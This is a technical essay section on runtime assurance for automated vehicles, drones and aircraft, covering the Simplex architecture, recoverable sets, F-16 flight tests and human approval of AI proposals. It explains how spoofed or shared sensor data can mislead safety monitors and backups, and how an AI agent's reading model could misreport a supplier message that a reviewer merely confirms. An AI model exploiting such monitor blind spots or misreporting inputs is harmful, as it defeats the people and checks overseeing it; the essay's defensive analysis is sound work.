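UN Regulation No. 155 makes cyber security a condition for selling new vehicles in the European Union, Japan and other places that apply it. A carmaker must have an audited system for managing cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life, including risks from suppliers. For each type of vehicle, it must assess the risks, take proportionate measures against them and test whether the measures work. Once the vehicles are on the road, it must watch for attacks, respond to them and report to the approval authority.

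An annex to the regulation lists threats to consider, including forged messages, spoofed satellite signals and tampered updates. It also lists protections to consider, such as having the vehicle verify the messages it receives. Makers must secure any part of the vehicle that runs aftermarket software. A companion rule, UN Regulation No. 156, covers software updates.

The regulation doesn't prescribe a microkernel, a memory-safe language or a particular message format. Carmakers can therefore adopt better methods as they appear, but two approved cars could differ greatly in how well they contain a compromised camera. The regulation covers only road vehicles, so a delivery drone needs no such approval.

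## Backup controllers and human approval

Isolation can keep an intruder in the camera software away from the motors, but the planner may still act on false camera data. Runtime assurance adds a safeguard just before the machine acts. A simple, well-tested monitor checks the main controller and switches control to a safe backup controller when the machine nears a safety limit.

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Crenshaw (2008) credits to a 2001 article by Lui Sha, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its parts as a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one controls the system. In the delivery drone, the high-performance controller might be a trained model that finds a fast route between buildings, and the safe controller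 might be a short program that makes the drone stop and hover.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Engineers have a fast sorting program that they can't verify and a slow one that they can. They let the fast program rearrange a list, but not add, remove or change items, and then check whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is correct even if the fast program is faulty.

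Steering commands are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. But a monitor can calculate where the command would take the machine. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might make the machine unstable and allow the rest. In his example, the Boeing 777, the normal controller is complex and the secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

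Engineers then have to verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the monitor or the backup, that the backup runs on time, and that it works despite every fault they have planned for. False sensor data may not be among those faults.

### The recoverable set

The recoverable set contains every state from which the backup can keep the machine within its limits from then on. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) call it the safe set in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. Their example of a state outside the set is a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't brake in time.

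For a car heading towards a fixed obstacle at distance d, the condition is

d ≥ v²/(2a) + v × t,

where v is the speed, a is the deceleration under braking, and t is the delay before the brakes take over. The table uses a deceleration of 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.5 seconds.

| Speed | Braking distance | Distance covered during the delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 5 m | 15 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 10 m | 50 m |
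| 30 m/s | 90 m | 15 m | 105 m |

At 20 m/s, the monitor must therefore switch before the obstacle is less than 50 metres away. Even 50 metres is too short if the main controller is accelerating at the time. At 3 m/s², the car would cover 10.4 metres during the delay, reach 21.5 m/s and need another 46.2 metres to stop, or 56.6 metres in all. The monitor has to allow for the worst command the main controller could give before the switch.

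Few machines have such a simple formula. A monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state and check that the machine would stay within its limits. Hobbs and colleagues warn that these predictions can become less accurate the further ahead they extend.

### Tests on an F-16

In September 2024, researchers tried a related system, Guardrails, on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 tests over five flights, in which a pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn.

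Guardrails blends the two sets of commands, whereas Simplex switches between them:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−β × max(0, h)).

Here h measures how far the system is from the edge of the recoverable set, and β determines how sharply the backup takes over. If β is 1, the backup's share λ is 5% when h is 3, 37% when h is 1, and 100% when h is 0.

| Limit | Setting | Result |
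|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 18,700 to 22,700 feet | The aircraft stayed within it |
| Geofence | A boundary on the map | The aircraft stayed within it |
| Load factor (the g-force on the pilot) | 0.2 to 4 g | The aircraft exceeded it by fractions of a g |

Singletary and colleagues claim a 100% success rate, which slightly overstates the results, given the overshoots in the last row. These occurred because the real aircraft responded differently from the simplified model, and a small margin could prevent them. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, and Guardrails began to intervene well above the floor. Singletary runs a company that develops such systems commercially.

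These tests are good evidence that a monitor with accurate data can restrain a hostile operator in a fast aircraft. They didn't include an AI pilot or false sensor data.

A simpler system, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, has already saved a life in ordinary service. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor called three times over the radio. Hobbs and colleagues report that at about the third call, the system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

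Dutle, Muñoz and Crespo (2024) note that NASA and the standards body ASTM have each published guidelines on using runtime assurance with unverified software in aircraft.

### When the monitor gets the same false data

In the usual Simplex design, both controllers receive the same sensor data, as *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes. If the monitor also relies on that data, one false reading can mislead the monitor and both controllers.

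Suppose the car calculates its distance to a wall from its satellite position and a map, and spoofing makes the wall seem 15 metres farther away than it is. At 20 m/s, the monitor switches when the calculated distance is 50 metres, but the true distance is 35. The car covers 10 metres before the brakes act, which leaves 25 metres for braking. It hits the wall at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 25), or about 12.2 m/s (44 km/h), even though the monitor and the brakes both worked as designed.

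*S3A* (2012) puts the monitor and backup on their own chip, which is a sensible way to protect a machine from malware in the main controller. But if that chip receives the same false position as the main controller, it will make the same mistake.

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) work out what a safety layer can share with the software it monitors without losing its safety guarantee. Their layer uses a simple lidar program to find obstacles that a trained model has missed, and then brakes. They prove that the guarantee is lost if the layer relies on any processing step that also feeds the model's obstacle detector, because a fault in that step could affect both. The layer can use the model's lane markings, which come from a separate branch of the software.

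But the guarantee assumes that every sensor works correctly. The trained model and the safety layer both use lidar, so an attacker who hides an obstacle from the lidar might defeat both.

### Separate sensors and wider margins

Designers can give the monitor its own sensor, such as a radar that measures the distance to the wall directly. This helps only if one attack can't corrupt both sensors. The extra sensor also gives attackers another way in, because a false radar echo could now stop the car. The backup needs trustworthy data too, and it is harder to mislead if it uses fewer inputs. For example, a backup that only brakes in a straight line needs very little data, unlike one that must know its position accurately to steer to the roadside.

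A second remedy is to widen the margin. If the position could be wrong by 15 metres, the monitor can switch at 65 metres instead of 50. The car will then sometimes brake for an obstacle that the main controller would have avoided. But the designer must know how large the error could be, and a spoofed receiver may report a false position with high confidence.

Slowing down also shortens the distance the car needs to stop. At 10 m/s, that distance is 15 metres, or 30 with the same allowance for error. Driving slower is a form of degraded operation, in which the machine continues with reduced speed or abilities. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes letting the main controller act freely only while the assumptions behind its safety hold. A conflict between two position sources could therefore be enough to slow the car, even before the monitor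 has identified which source is wrong.

Degraded operation may have a time limit. *A Safety Constrained Control Framework for UAVs in GPS Denied Environment* (2019) considers a drone whose position estimate becomes less certain the longer satellite spoofing lasts. The paper defines the escape time as how long the error stays tolerable with high confidence. If the possible error grew by half a metre a second and the route allowed for 15 metres, the drone would have 30 seconds to leave the spoofing transmitter's range or land.

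The designer must also choose when to return control. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish monitors that return control as soon as the machine is back in the recoverable set from latched monitors, which wait for a release condition. A latched monitor seems better after spoofing, because a receiver that has only partly recovered could make the machine appear safe.

### The price of needless stops

Bansal and colleagues measured the downsides of caution in a driving simulator. They made the main controller fail to detect a parked obstacle, either in the car's lane or close by in the next lane, and ran each combination ten times.

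| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes finished, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Strict safety layer | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Safety layer with lane markings | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The strict layer prevented every collision but also stopped the car for an obstacle that wasn't in its way. With lane markings, the safety layer usually only released the throttle. The simulator ended a run whenever emergency braking stopped the car, whereas a real car could check again and drive on, so the strict layer's result probably overstates how much its stops would disrupt driving.

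Using lane markings exposes the safety layer to a new attack, in which someone could shift the detected lane boundary so that an obstacle in the car's path appears to be in the next lane. Bansal and colleagues reply that a car needs correct lane detection to drive safely anyway. This is a reasonable answer for accidental faults, which seldom affect lane and obstacle detection together, but an attacker could target both. They find that when both fail, the risk is at least as high with lane markings as with the strict layer.

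Designers can reduce needless stops in other ways. In a separate simulation, the safety layer alerted the planner to the missed obstacle, and the car finished 29 of 39 routes by changing course early. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) let a robot compute its recoverable set for the current situation and choose among several backups. They report that the robot stayed safe when they injected faults.

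Needless stops are also a security problem. An attacker who can't steer a car into a wall may still be able to block a road by causing the monitors in several cars to apply the brakes.

### Machines without a safe place to stop

A backup controller needs a safe state to put the machine in. Hobbs and colleagues give stopping for cars and for aircraft that can land vertically, circling for fixed-wing aircraft, and certain orbits for spacecraft.

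| System | Usual safe state | What can make it unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Stopped | Fast traffic behind it |
| Delivery drone | Hovering, or on the ground | A low battery, or people below |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | Circling | Low fuel, or a false position near high ground |
| Warning system | None | Silence may hide an attack, and a false alarm may provoke a response |

Which state is safe can depend on the data that an attacker has corrupted. Stopped propellers are safe on the ground, but in the Pendleton crashes a false altitude led the software to stop them in the air. Circling works only if the aircraft's estimate of its position is roughly correct. A nuclear warning system has no equivalent of braking, so its designers can't rely on a backup that simply switches it off.

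A backup controller may also keep a vehicle safe but prevent it from completing its task. For example, a drone that landed whenever a reading was doubtful would rarely deliver a parcel. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier work focuses on hazards such as collisions and leaving the road. It proposes checking whether a command would still let the vehicle reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget.

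### Human approval

Human approval reverses the roles in the F-16 tests, where software restrained a person. Here, software proposes an action and a person accepts or rejects it. The reviewer does the monitor's job and needs accurate information and enough time to use it.

In the braking example, a person can't approve each decision in time, because the car travels another 10 metres during a half-second delay. Human approval is more realistic for purchases, sanctions alerts and some military decisions. But at Maven's maximum rate, 20 people would each have 72 seconds per target, which might be enough to look at an image but hardly enough to ask a supplier where it came from.

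People also tend to rely too much on automated output and discount contrary information, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls automation bias. The report cites research from settings such as aviation in which users overlooked problems that a system failed to flag and acted on incorrect advice. Corrupted input can cause both errors. A detector gives no alert for a vehicle hidden from it, and a forged ship track can trigger a false alert with high confidence.

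The aviation research was on older systems without AI, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites evidence of the bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. The effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable users are, so a failure rate measured in a hospital would be a poor estimate of the rate in a targeting cell.

The evidence on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, cites Rice and others (2008), who found more reliance under time pressure, and Rieger and Manzey (2022), who found less. More time alone may therefore not make reviewers more sceptical, but they still need time to consult another source.

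The information the reviewer can see probably matters more. Suppose the parts agent asks an employee to approve an order for 20 propellers from Alder at $36 each, but Alder will charge $45. Either the reading model misreported Alder's message or Alder lied in it.

| What the employee sees | The model misreported the message | Alder lied in the message |
|---|---|---|
| Only the proposed order | Nothing looks wrong | Nothing looks wrong |
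| The order and Alder's message | The prices conflict | Nothing looks wrong |
| The order, the message and last week's invoice for $45 | The prices conflict | The prices conflict |

In the first row, approval only confirms the corrupted input. An employee who can see the original message can catch processing errors, but needs independent evidence to tell whether the message itself is false. People also may not check the evidence they have. Automation bias occurs in medical diagnosis even though doctors usually have the scan in front of them.

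An average detection rate can therefore mislead, as it can for automated checks. Suppose, using invented rates, that employees who can see the messages catch 80% of the false prices that come from misreported messages and 10% of those that come from lies. If 100 false prices were split evenly between the two, the employees would catch 45. If attackers used only lies, the employees would catch 10 out of 100. An organization could measure its own rates by planting false cases, but these would have to include forgeries that pass the software's checks.

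Human approval works best when it is safe to refuse. An employee who doubts Alder's price can wait a day and phone to check it with little harm, but for an officer who doubts a missile warning, waiting could be as dangerous as acting.
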